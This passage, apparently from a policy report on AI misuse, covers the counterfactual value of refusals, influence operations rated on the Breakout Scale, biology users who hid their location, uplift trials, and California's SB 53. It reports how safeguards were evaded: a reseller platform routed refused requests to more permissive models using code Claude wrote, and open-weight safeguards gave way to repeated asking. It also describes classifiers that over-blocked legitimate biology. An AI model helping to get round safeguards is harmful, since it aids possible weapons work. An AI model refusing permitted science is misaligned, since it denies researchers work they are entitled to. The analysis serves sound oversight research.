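A refusal can deny someone an ability only until open-weight models gain it, so the delay may be shorter than these figures. Suppose closed models learn to do something in September and open-weight models catch up the following March. Refusing a request in September can deny the ability for six months, but refusing it in December can deny it for only three. If open-weight models can already do the task, as is probably true of flirting by text and writing insults about a politician, a refusal causes no delay. Actors without good hardware may have to wait longer, since Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips take up to a year to match the best ones.

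The ability to attack software is a recent example of the delay. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Within about five months, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind. This comparison comes from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the post's simulated tests.

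A temporary refusal can prevent some harm permanently if defenders use the time. In the five months before GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders who had Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in critical software, and any they fixed stayed fixed afterward.

### "They would have used something else"

People often give this as a reason why a provider's refusals or other safeguards make no difference. That claim can be nearly true for a single provider, but it is much less true for several providers together.

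In the table below, the best alternative to the provider's model belongs to a rival company. The third-best option is an open-weight model that gives the actor a 0.20 chance of success, a figure added here for illustration. The actor always uses the best option still available.

| Who refuses | Best means left | Expected harm | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | This model (0.30) | 30 | 0 |
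| The rival alone | This model (0.30) | 30 | 0 |
| This provider alone | The rival's model (0.25) | 25 | 5 |
| Both, with the open-weight model available | The open-weight model (0.20) | 20 | 10 |
| Both, with no open-weight model available | No AI (0.10) | 10 | 20 |

With no open-weight model available, this provider prevents 5 by refusing alone, its rival prevents 0 by refusing alone, and the two prevent 20 by refusing together. The value of each refusal therefore depends on what the other company does. This provider's refusal prevents 5 if the rival is still helping and 20 if the rival has already refused.

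With more companies, each is in the same position as the mining companies in the asbestos example. If ten companies had equally good models and no other AI was available, the first nine refusals would prevent nothing and the tenth would prevent 20. The argument that the actor would go elsewhere depends on what the other companies choose, and they may be relying on the same argument.

The last row cannot be achieved today for many kinds of misuse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards on recent open-weight models barely hindered its tests. One model sometimes refused, but it complied after testers repeated the request a few times. The two companies in the table can prevent at most 10 by refusing together when such a model is available, and less as open-weight models improve.

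Refusing together therefore matters most for abilities that only closed models have. If an actor makes one attempt a month and open-weight models offer no help for six months, the two companies can prevent 6 × 20 = 120 units of expected harm, while one company acting alone can prevent 30. A company deciding how strict to be about a new ability should ask whether its competitors will be equally strict and how soon an open-weight model will have the same ability. Refusing also helps when it leaves an actor with a worse model, as when Anthropic's blocks confined a virus researcher to the company's weakest models.

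The argument that "they would have used something else" was largely right for the Takaichi campaign. Refusals by every American company would probably have changed little, because the operators had plenty of staff and may already have had Chinese models on their own computers. Social media platforms could remove the campaign's accounts whichever model had written the posts, and according to the user, they removed almost 200 in the first few days.

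GTG-15001 also had other models and could recruit people, and it bought access to Claude through resellers that helped it rotate accounts, so Anthropic's bans alone may have done little lasting damage. But the studio still needed app stores to reach its users, and had worked to hide things from their reviewers, including a browser inside the apps that sent payments to outside processors. Anthropic told other AI companies how the studio was using their models, and told Apple and Google the names behind the apps and how the studio had got them through review.

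## Influence operations measured by how far they spread

The posts attacking Takaichi reached almost nobody, which probably limited the damage more than ChatGPT's refusal did. OpenAI grades reach on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* in 2020. He was then director of investigations at Graphika, a company that studies online networks, and later joined OpenAI.

Nimmo designed the scale because the impact of influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway opinion or politics, is hard to measure even for the people who run them. Outside investigators usually don't know what an operation is trying to achieve, so Nimmo used only evidence that they can observe as soon as a post appears and that others can check. Brookings, the think tank that published the paper, explains that analysts can use the scale without measuring whether anyone's behaviour changed.

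| Category | How far the operation spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | False claims on X that someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | An Iranian operation's social media comments |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Russian promotion of a supposed institute in Israel |
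| Four | Beyond social media, into mainstream media | The same Iranian operation's articles under fake names |
| Five | Amplification by celebrities, politicians or other prominent people | A Russian operation in Latin America |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None in OpenAI's reports by October 2026 |

The categories are ranks, so Category Four doesn't mean twice the spread of Category Two, and an average across operations would mean little. An operation's category depends on which barriers it crosses, not how many people it reaches. A dozen Telegram channels with 15,000 followers each might stay in Category Three despite having up to 180,000 followers between them, while an article with 500 readers on a small news site could reach Category Four.

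An operation can qualify for Category Six, the highest, just by calling for violence. A threatening post that nobody shares could then rank above a false story that a president repeats. The top category therefore doesn't always indicate wide reach, though this ranking may be sensible for an investigator deciding what to deal with first.

### Thousands of articles and one radio station

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a French advertising company whose network published at least 8,913 articles that AI had written or rewritten. Anthropic rated this operation Category Two. It rated a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, which broadcast through an existing radio station, Category Four.

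A radio station already has listeners, so an operation that gets on air doesn't have to build an audience. The French company could produce articles cheaply but still had to get people to read them. In an interview published by Michigan Public (2024), Nimmo said of OpenAI's first cases that AI helps operators write more and translate better but doesn't solve the problem of distribution.

The two ratings don't show how either operation would have done without AI. The French company might have published a few hundred articles, or none. The radio station would still have had its listeners, but the operation might have had less to broadcast.

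### A school event in Peru and a politician in Poland

The operation that OpenAI calls "Dark Clark" spread further still, although its operators mostly used ChatGPT for office work. It is one of two cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. The operators worked from Russia and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, its first case at that level.

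NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) attributes the high rating to a political figure's public response. The operators told their superiors that they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and got schools to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news report about one school's event then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

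The evidence for each step of this story is different.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In May 2026 the operators emailed schools in Lima under a false name | Their own internal report |
| A school held an event about Ukraine that featured Bandera | A report in the Peruvian outlet Extra |
| The story reached Poland and a politician reacted | Polish press coverage |
| The email caused the event | The operators' claim, which fits the press coverage |
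| People in Peru or Poland thought worse of Ukraine as a result | None in the published accounts |

The fourth step matters most because the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's warning that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". Someone who had read about the school in a newspaper could have written a report that matched the coverage just as well. An internal report from before the first article, or a copy of the email from one of the schools, would be much better evidence.

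The rating depends on whether the email caused the event, as well as on how far the story spread. If it did, the operation arguably belongs in Category Six, because getting a school to teach something is a concrete action. Otherwise, the politician was reacting to a real event that the Russians had only claimed as their own, and the case for Category Five is much weaker.

In October 2024, OpenAI put Stop News, a Russian operation, in Category Three, largely because of its apparent "information partnerships". OpenAI later concluded that the partnerships were probably fictional, so a database that copied the original rating would have relied on evidence that was probably false. By August 2025, the main X account of the operation's Africa-focused brand had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets.

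Some of Dark Clark's other effects are better supported. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that at least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. ChatGPT may therefore have contributed directly to some of the operation's reach, even though making fakes was a minority of its work.

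### The reach of a campaign and the contribution of a model

The second case in OpenAI's October report is a better comparison because the same Iranian operators used ChatGPT for two jobs. They had it generate batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies, and OpenAI rated the commenting Category Two. They also used it to polish long articles and write pitches to editors in the names of seven invented journalists. Around a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of these articles, and OpenAI rated that part Category Four.

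The French network published about 90 times as many articles as the Iranians but got a lower rating. The number of articles was a poor guide to reach because the Iranians had persuaded editors to give them access to an existing audience.

AI can still contribute a lot to an operation that spreads widely. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians because it helped them write English that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought they would have struggled to do this a few years earlier. If he is right, ChatGPT gave them uplift in the part of the work that produced the Category Four rating. But OpenAI thought the operators might be a commercial firm running campaigns for hire. Such a firm could perhaps have paid an English-speaking editor instead, in which case much of ChatGPT's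 contribution was substitution.

Two invented campaigns show why the reach of a whole operation is a bad measure of what a model added:

| People reached | Automated articles | Planted news stories |
|---|---|---|
| With the model | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Without any AI | 2,000 | 495,000 |
| Contribution of AI | 18,000 | 5,000 |

The planted stories would get the higher category, and an editor or a government would be right to worry about them more. But AI adds more than three times as many people to the reach of the automated articles as to that of the planted stories. How much AI adds to reach is also separate from how much of the work it does, and the same distinction applied to the espionage group that used Claude Code.

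None of the five operations in OpenAI's May 2024 report scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Dark Clark later spread much further, and AI improved rapidly in between. But its rating is weak evidence that better models are making propaganda spread further, because the operation relied on impersonation, a front organisation and the press.

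OpenAI has also found that operations that get into real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts. This partly follows from how the scale is defined, since getting into mainstream media qualifies an operation for Category Four. Readership figures would strengthen the finding. OpenAI once rated a Chinese operation Category Four for placing articles in Latin American media, although the operators may have paid for some of the placements and OpenAI couldn't independently establish how many people engaged with the articles.

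### Separating AI activity from everything else

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) has separate headings for the actor, AI activity, non-AI activity and impact. It describes Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a website and a street address in Israel.

OpenAI lists as AI activity the social media posts promoting the institute's articles, replies to Substack users, German posts for a Telegram channel, and logos for a dozen channels. It lists the institute's own website as non-AI activity. OpenAI checked 36 of the website's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The website also had a "sovereignty index" favourable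 to Russia and reports critical of Western countries.

This division prevents mistakes about what AI was used for. OpenAI banned accounts promoting a fake research institute, whose operators had used ChatGPT mainly for advertising. Most of the articles that OpenAI checked had been written by real scholars, but someone who read only about the ban might assume that ChatGPT had written the research.

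The heading "non-AI activity" is not quite accurate, though, because OpenAI establishes only that its own models didn't produce the website's articles and country reports. Some of the articles appear to be machine translations, and another company's model could have written the reports. A better heading would be "activity without our models", with an "unknown" entry for whether the operators used someone else's.

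OpenAI also gives one impact rating for the whole operation, the lower end of Category Three. Most of the posts got few views, while the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. For many of those channels, OpenAI describes no use of AI beyond a logo and requests for summaries of their activity. The best evidence of reach therefore comes largely from channels for which ChatGPT may have done little. Rating the posts and the channels separately, as OpenAI did six weeks later with the Iranian articles and comments, would have made this clear.

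The August report doesn't include the number of accounts or posts, so readers can't tell how much of the promotion ChatGPT wrote. It also doesn't cover what the operators could have done without AI, or whether the posts continued after the ban. An investigator could often check the last point by looking at the same social media accounts a month later, which would also give some evidence of what the operators fell back on.

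OpenAI thought the institute's potential mattered more than its audience, because the operators had built something credible that they could expand. The Council on Foreign Relations also considers its reach modest, and notes that the institute still lists UNICEF as a partner although UNICEF denies the partnership. The Breakout Scale can't measure this potential, since it grades only how far an operation has already spread. A platform deciding whether to remove the institute's accounts would need to judge separately what the operators could do next.

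### An audience is not a change of mind

An influence operation's reach shows that people could have seen its message, but not that they read it, believed it or did anything differently. Wanless (2020) observes in *On Disinformation* that an operation's effects are hard to measure even after someone has exposed it.

The Polish politician's reaction illustrates the difficulty. Bandera was already reviled in Poland, and OpenAI wrote that the Russian fake "both fed on, and fed into" old tensions between Poles and Ukrainians. The politician may have held the same view of Bandera's supporters for years and found a new occasion to express it. In that case, the operation gained publicity without changing the politician's mind, though the publicity could have affected other people.

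Small audiences can matter more than large ones. If a million people see a false story and one in 100,000 changes their vote, the story changes ten votes. If a misleading report reaches only 20 officials but leads two of them to change a government's policy, it probably does more harm. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the related criticism that the Breakout Scale suits operations that try to go viral but has limits for others.

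Harassment is another example. The Chinese operation that placed articles in Latin America also targeted the dissident Cai Xia on social media, where OpenAI saw no significant engagement from real users. The operation probably failed if it aimed to turn the public against her, but it could have intimidated her even if nobody else read the posts.

Researchers could measure a change of belief by surveying two similar groups before and after only one of them sees the content. For the Peruvian event, they could have compared pupils' views of Ukraine at schools that held it and schools that didn't. Investigators who discover an operation months later have usually missed the chance to run the first survey. Reach is often the best evidence they can get, and a record should label it as reach, not impact.

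### Can office work keep a campaign running?

In Dark Clark, the model mostly wrote internal reports. These mattered because propaganda teams have managers and budgets like other organisations, and a team that can't show results may lose its funding. The Russian team wasn't the only one to use a model this way, as the operator behind the Takaichi plan also used ChatGPT for status reports.

Suppose the campaign of planted stories in the earlier table has a 10% chance of closing if its staff have to write their own reports. It would reach 500,000 fewer people if it closed, so using AI to write the reports adds an expected 50,000 people to its reach. That is ten times the 5,000 in the table, and more than AI adds to the reach of the automated articles. The result depends on the 10% figure, for which there is no published evidence in the Dark Clark case.

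AI could also help a campaign by saving its operators time. If an operator spends 8 hours of a 40-hour week on reports and ChatGPT cuts that to 2, the time left for the campaign rises from 32 hours to 38, or by 19%. But the operator might work fewer hours instead. Linvill thought the Russians were using AI to "do less work", which would leave the campaign no larger.

The operators' exaggerated claims complicate the argument further, because well-written reports of false successes could keep a campaign funded when it achieves nothing. An honest report might have led the managers to spend the money on something more effective. ChatGPT would then have helped the team survive while making Russian propaganda less efficient overall.

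Investigators could test some of this by counting the fake documents and planted stories each month before and after the operators began using ChatGPT for reports. A rise would support the idea that ChatGPT freed up time, especially if similar teams without it showed no rise. Messages from managers would be better evidence about funding, particularly if the managers had threatened to close the team or praised its reports when renewing its budget.

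The campaign's activity after the ban is harder to interpret. If it slowed down, that could be because the operators lost ChatGPT or because of the publicity, since OpenAI also exposed the operation and shared information with the authorities. If it carried on as before, the reports may not have mattered, or the operators may have moved to another model.

A provider also has reasons not to make blocking such reports its main aim. A request to summarise the week's work for a manager looks much like ordinary office work, so a filter strict enough to stop it would probably block many legitimate requests. The requests also helped OpenAI's investigators, because the operators had described their front organisation, methods and supposed successes in them.

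## Biological research by users who hid who they were

OpenAI knew from the rest of the Dark Clark accounts that the operators' office work served a propaganda campaign. Anthropic was less certain about five cases of biological research in its September 2026 report, because it never learned what the work was ultimately for. The users were working scientists who had hidden their location to reach Claude. Their research could help make medicines and vaccines as well as weapons. Anthropic reports no harm from the work and writes, "we do not assert that they intended harm".

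| Subject | User | Purpose | Concealment | Claude's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes carry | Virologists on a reseller's platform; work planned at a military institute | Funding to study changes that help the virus spread and escape immunity | US servers, a service that keeps no records | Refused to help with the application; later edited research documents |
| Bird flu | One researcher with a credible institution | Understanding how the virus adapts to mammals | US server, anonymous email address | Planning, data analysis, editing |
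| The virus family that includes smallpox and mpox | One customer of a reseller; a state-associated laboratory | Funding to study how the viruses evade immunity | Random email address, anonymising servers | Drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| Venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | New painkillers and antidepressants | Evasion of the regional block | Helped build a catalogue of venom molecules and software to redesign them |
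| Toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Mostly described as medical | Evasion of the regional block, vague progress reports | Helped with computer redesign and co-wrote the reports |

The chikungunya application was for *gain-of-function* research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Anthropic's *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocked it. The platform served dozens of life scientists, and its developers treated such refusals as a fault in their product. They sent sensitive requests to more permissive models from other companies and set up a test that failed if any of these requests reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developers had described as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. Gounder notes in *Anthropic report* (2026) that Anthropic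 didn't say whether the other model answered the request Claude had refused.

### Intent, access and consequences

A misuse attempt needs a harmful or forbidden purpose. An investigator could decide whether these cases qualify by asking what the users intended, whether they broke the provider's access rules, or what their work might lead to.

All of these users broke the access rules, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude where they live. The violation is the easiest fact to establish, but it is weak evidence of purpose, since a student in the same country who used Claude for homework would break the same rule. Anthropic's classifiers let most of the venom and toxin work through by design, so a scientist in a supported country could presumably have had the same help without a ban.

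Nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the research was intended for weapons. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said the company didn't know "if the research was meant to be weaponised", as Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, but found gain-of-function work at a military institution concerning. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before publication, told Volz that the users were "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Anthropic's published evidence doesn't establish that. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that these diseases already threaten public health, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself, and that the American military funds similar work. To judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme, Koblentz would look at the scientists'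 publications and their institution's ties and funding. Outsiders can't do that here because Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries to avoid exposing the scientists to harm.

Anyone who uses Claude from a blocked country has to hide their location, whether they work on weapons or vaccines, so hiding it doesn't show which users have bad intent. Koblentz thought the users might simply have wanted the best tools for their research and careers.

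The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins imprecise in progress reports for the national programme. This vagueness is better evidence of weapons work, because the researcher didn't need it to get access to Claude. But scientists have ordinary reasons to be vague about unpublished work. If one in 100 such researchers worked on weapons, and those researchers were four times as likely as the others to write vague reports, the vagueness would raise the probability of weapons work from 1% to about 4%. That might justify a closer look, but not an entry that describes the researcher as a weapons developer.

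A researcher may describe their work honestly and still be wrong about its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A record should therefore list the user's intent separately from that of whoever directs the work.

Possible consequences alone are too broad a test, since much research on dangerous viruses could in principle help someone make a weapon. The chikungunya and bird flu cases fit the definition of a misuse attempt best, because Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block work that makes viruses more dangerous. The other three fit only if evading a location rule counts as a forbidden purpose, which stretches the meaning of "purpose". "Access violation, purpose unknown" would be a more accurate label for them.

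### What "primarily clerical" means

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Because the classifiers block such work on stronger models, all of the exchanges were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class. After examining the messages in detail, Anthropic estimated that the uplift was "primarily clerical" and substantially lower than a stronger model would have provided. It said this was consistent with what it already knew about the two models, which can't do expert-level biology.

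The estimate is plausible because Anthropic is well placed to compare its own models. But it is based partly on the models' general abilities, so it is less independent than it sounds. The word "clerical" also doesn't seem to fit the help Anthropic lists, which included designing studies, interpreting results and deciding which experiments to prioritise. A record should list these tasks separately from the judgement so readers can see what the judgement covers.

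Transcripts also don't show what the researcher would have done without Claude. If Claude advised running one experiment before another, the researcher may have been planning to do that anyway, or the advice may have saved six months of fruitless work. The transcript could look the same in both cases. It also wouldn't show whether the researcher followed the advice, whether the experiment worked, or what colleagues and other software contributed.

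For the smallpox-family funding application, by contrast, Claude did substantive scientific work, supplying the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. But a laboratory with high-containment facilities presumably knows how to apply for funding. If its staff could have written an equally good application in a few weeks, Claude mainly saved them time.

### Comparing people with and without AI

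Researchers can measure uplift more directly with a *randomised controlled trial*, which randomly assigns people to work with or without AI. This makes it unlikely that one group did better just because its members were more skilled.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a biology laboratory, which took place in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

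Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

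The trial showed signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69% of its members succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of the other group. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose materials, and people who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

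Other trials have tested knowledge and planning instead of laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices on eight sets of questions and computer tasks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which small groups had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and lists Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have run such a trial by then. In April 2026, Anthropic published a harder test of Claude Mythos Preview, in which biologists with PhD-level training wrote a laboratory protocol for making a virus. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small November trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan with either a new model, Beam, or the Chinese model Kimi K3. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language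 Models* (2026) gives the ratios for the first two trials in this table.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Novices, 8 to 10 per group | Written plan | Scores 2.53 times the control group's with Claude Opus 4, and 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | 57 novices | Questions and computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with mid-2025 models |
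| Active Site | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | PhD-level biologists, 6 to 12 per group | Written protocol | On average 4.3 errors that would ruin the procedure with Mythos Preview, and 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |
| Beam | A small number of novices | Written plan | No significant difference between Beam and Kimi K3 |

The 4.16 figure and the Active Site result come from similar people using models of the same generation, so most of the gap probably reflects the difference between answering questions and doing hands-on work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends measuring information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately instead of comparing such figures directly.

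The Beam trial compares one model with another. In the earlier example of one attack, this corresponds to the gap between 0.30 and 0.25 rather than the gap between 0.30 and 0.10. The report still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. Low scores with both models would make that plausible, but a small trial needs a group without AI to establish it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term, partly because the word implies an improvement. That would misdescribe the Active Site completion rates, which were slightly lower in the group with AI.

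### From novices to experts, and from old models to new ones

None of these trials matches the bird flu case. Active Site's participants could use Sonnet 4, one of the models the researcher used, but they were novices. The biologists in Anthropic's April trial had training closer to the researcher's, but they used much stronger models.

An expert usually has less to gain from a model than a novice, but can ask better questions, spot wrong answers and carry out good advice. Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one warned Anthropic that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field. Two months later, Anthropic reported that the next model, Mythos 5, gave more scientific capability to users with more expertise.

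Ratios can also make a small gain look larger than a big one. If AI raised a novice's chance of completing a project from 0.1% to 0.3%, the chance would triple. If it raised a specialist laboratory's chance from 20% to 25%, the chance would grow by only a quarter, but its gain in percentage points would be 25 times the novice's. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes a similar argument about state programmes, which already have the staff, equipment and data to turn modest help into results.

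One exercise suggests how much AI can now help trained people. Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using AI and asked each pair to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI, but the pairs took 16 hours. No pair worked without AI, so the time saved is an expert guess, and nobody tested the plans in a field.

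New model releases create a similar problem. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running, according to a co-author's post published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The co-author suggests running such trials about twice a year. Newer models also don't always do better in a given trial. Biologists using Opus 4.6 made more ruinous errors on average than an earlier group using Opus 4.5 (6.6 versus 5.6), perhaps because the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

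Even so, the "primarily clerical" judgement shouldn't be applied to current models. Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a skilled user with dangerous research, but that it can't give the same assurance about today's. In August 2026, it judged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

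Most of the trials and the classifiers focus on novices, but the users in all five cases were scientists. Records of observed use can help correct this focus. Trials with experts will be harder to run, as METR explains in its post, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define for new research than for a known procedure.

### Recording a harm that hasn't happened

A database of realised harm, such as the AI Incident Database, would omit all five cases. The OECD's monitor could include them as hazards, but it would list them beside the plan for a data centre in orbit without indicating which mattered more.

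Leaving out potential harm makes sense for a record of what has gone wrong, but it is a serious gap for someone deciding who should have access to a model, because the worst outcome in biology is very unlikely and very harmful. If a laboratory has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an outbreak that kills a million people, the expected number of deaths is 10. If a model raises that chance to 1.2 in 100,000, the expected number rises to 12, so the counterfactual harm is 2 expected deaths.

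A single severity score can't represent this case well. A score of 0 would hide it, while a score based on the possible loss would make it look worse than every fraud and hacking case combined. The record needs separate fields for realised harm (none known), the size of the possible loss, the change in its probability, and the basis for that estimate.

The record should also give the change as a range, because research on a virus can lead to a vaccine, so help with it might reduce the danger. If the change could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5 in 100,000, the record should give a range from 1 death prevented to 5 deaths caused. An investigator with no basis even for a range should enter "unknown" instead of multiplying a guess by a million.

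Forecasts give a rough idea of how likely a severe human-caused outbreak is. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and biology experts about the Active Site trial. They also asked for the probability that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when respondents imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without.

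If an outbreak killed 100,000 people, the extra 0.4 percentage points would mean 400 expected deaths. That estimate is worldwide, so nobody could attribute it to one account or one model. The forecasters also disagreed, and in the first survey the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Parry and colleagues found that the answers moved closer together after respondents saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts.

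### When ordinary science counts as misuse

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. The CNN story *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) described all 35 or so as having "potentially concerning activity". If only five did, a database that relied on the story would overstate the number sevenfold. Anthropic hasn't published how many had notable potential for misuse, so nobody else can correct the count.

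Treating biology as suspicious also hinders scientists. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a weaker model, knowing that this would affect many legitimate users. In August it changed the classifier, which cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says that Fable 5 still isn't usable for professional biology research because it blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. If these blocks delay a treatment, that is also a harm, but no misuse database has a field for it.

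Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for proof can leave society exposed. Companies currently decide for themselves how to resolve it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objects that these companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*.

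A provider can reasonably refuse a request because the worst outcome would be terrible, even if the user is probably harmless, but recording that user as a misuser requires evidence about the user. Otherwise a cautious provider's refusals would be counted as evidence that misuse is common, which could then be used to justify more refusals.

Anthropic now thinks the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes that verify users' identities. Verification would let it help many scientists without guessing their intent from each request. But it can't help a vaccine researcher in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so some legitimate scientists will still have a reason to hide who they are.

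## Legal tests for when an AI-related harm must be reported

Anthropic could choose whether to disclose its biology cases. Under a mandatory reporting law, a company has to decide within days whether its model contributed enough to an event to make it reportable, usually without knowing what would have happened without the model. California and the European Union set quite different tests for that decision.

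### What California counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A developer has 15 days after discovering a *critical safety incident* to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Any of these four events counts:

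1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

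When a customer uses a model to harm other people, usually only the second could apply. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

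Under the last condition, who directs the attack matters more than how much of the work the model does. A hacker who did $2 billion of damage while closely supervising an AI agent would probably fall outside it. The people behind GTG-1002 made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, and a company could argue that this was meaningful oversight.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but the fine for failing to report, up to $1 million, applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must also publish safety frameworks.

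### Public information and material contribution

SB 53 excludes risks from information that the public could already get "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model. A company can't claim this exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot provides the same information. The baseline for marginal risk is therefore what the public could find without foundation models.

This exclusion is the closest SB 53 comes to a substitution test, but it depends on whether the information was available, even if the actor could not have found or understood it. Suppose an actor has a 0.10 chance of success with a library and a 0.30 chance with a model that explains the library's contents. On the earlier scale, the model adds 20 units of expected harm, yet its developer could argue that the exclusion applies. That argument would be weaker if the model had adapted the information to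 the actor's plan, since similar advice might not exist anywhere else. It would be weaker still for an agent that had broken into a network, because the agent would have done more than output information.

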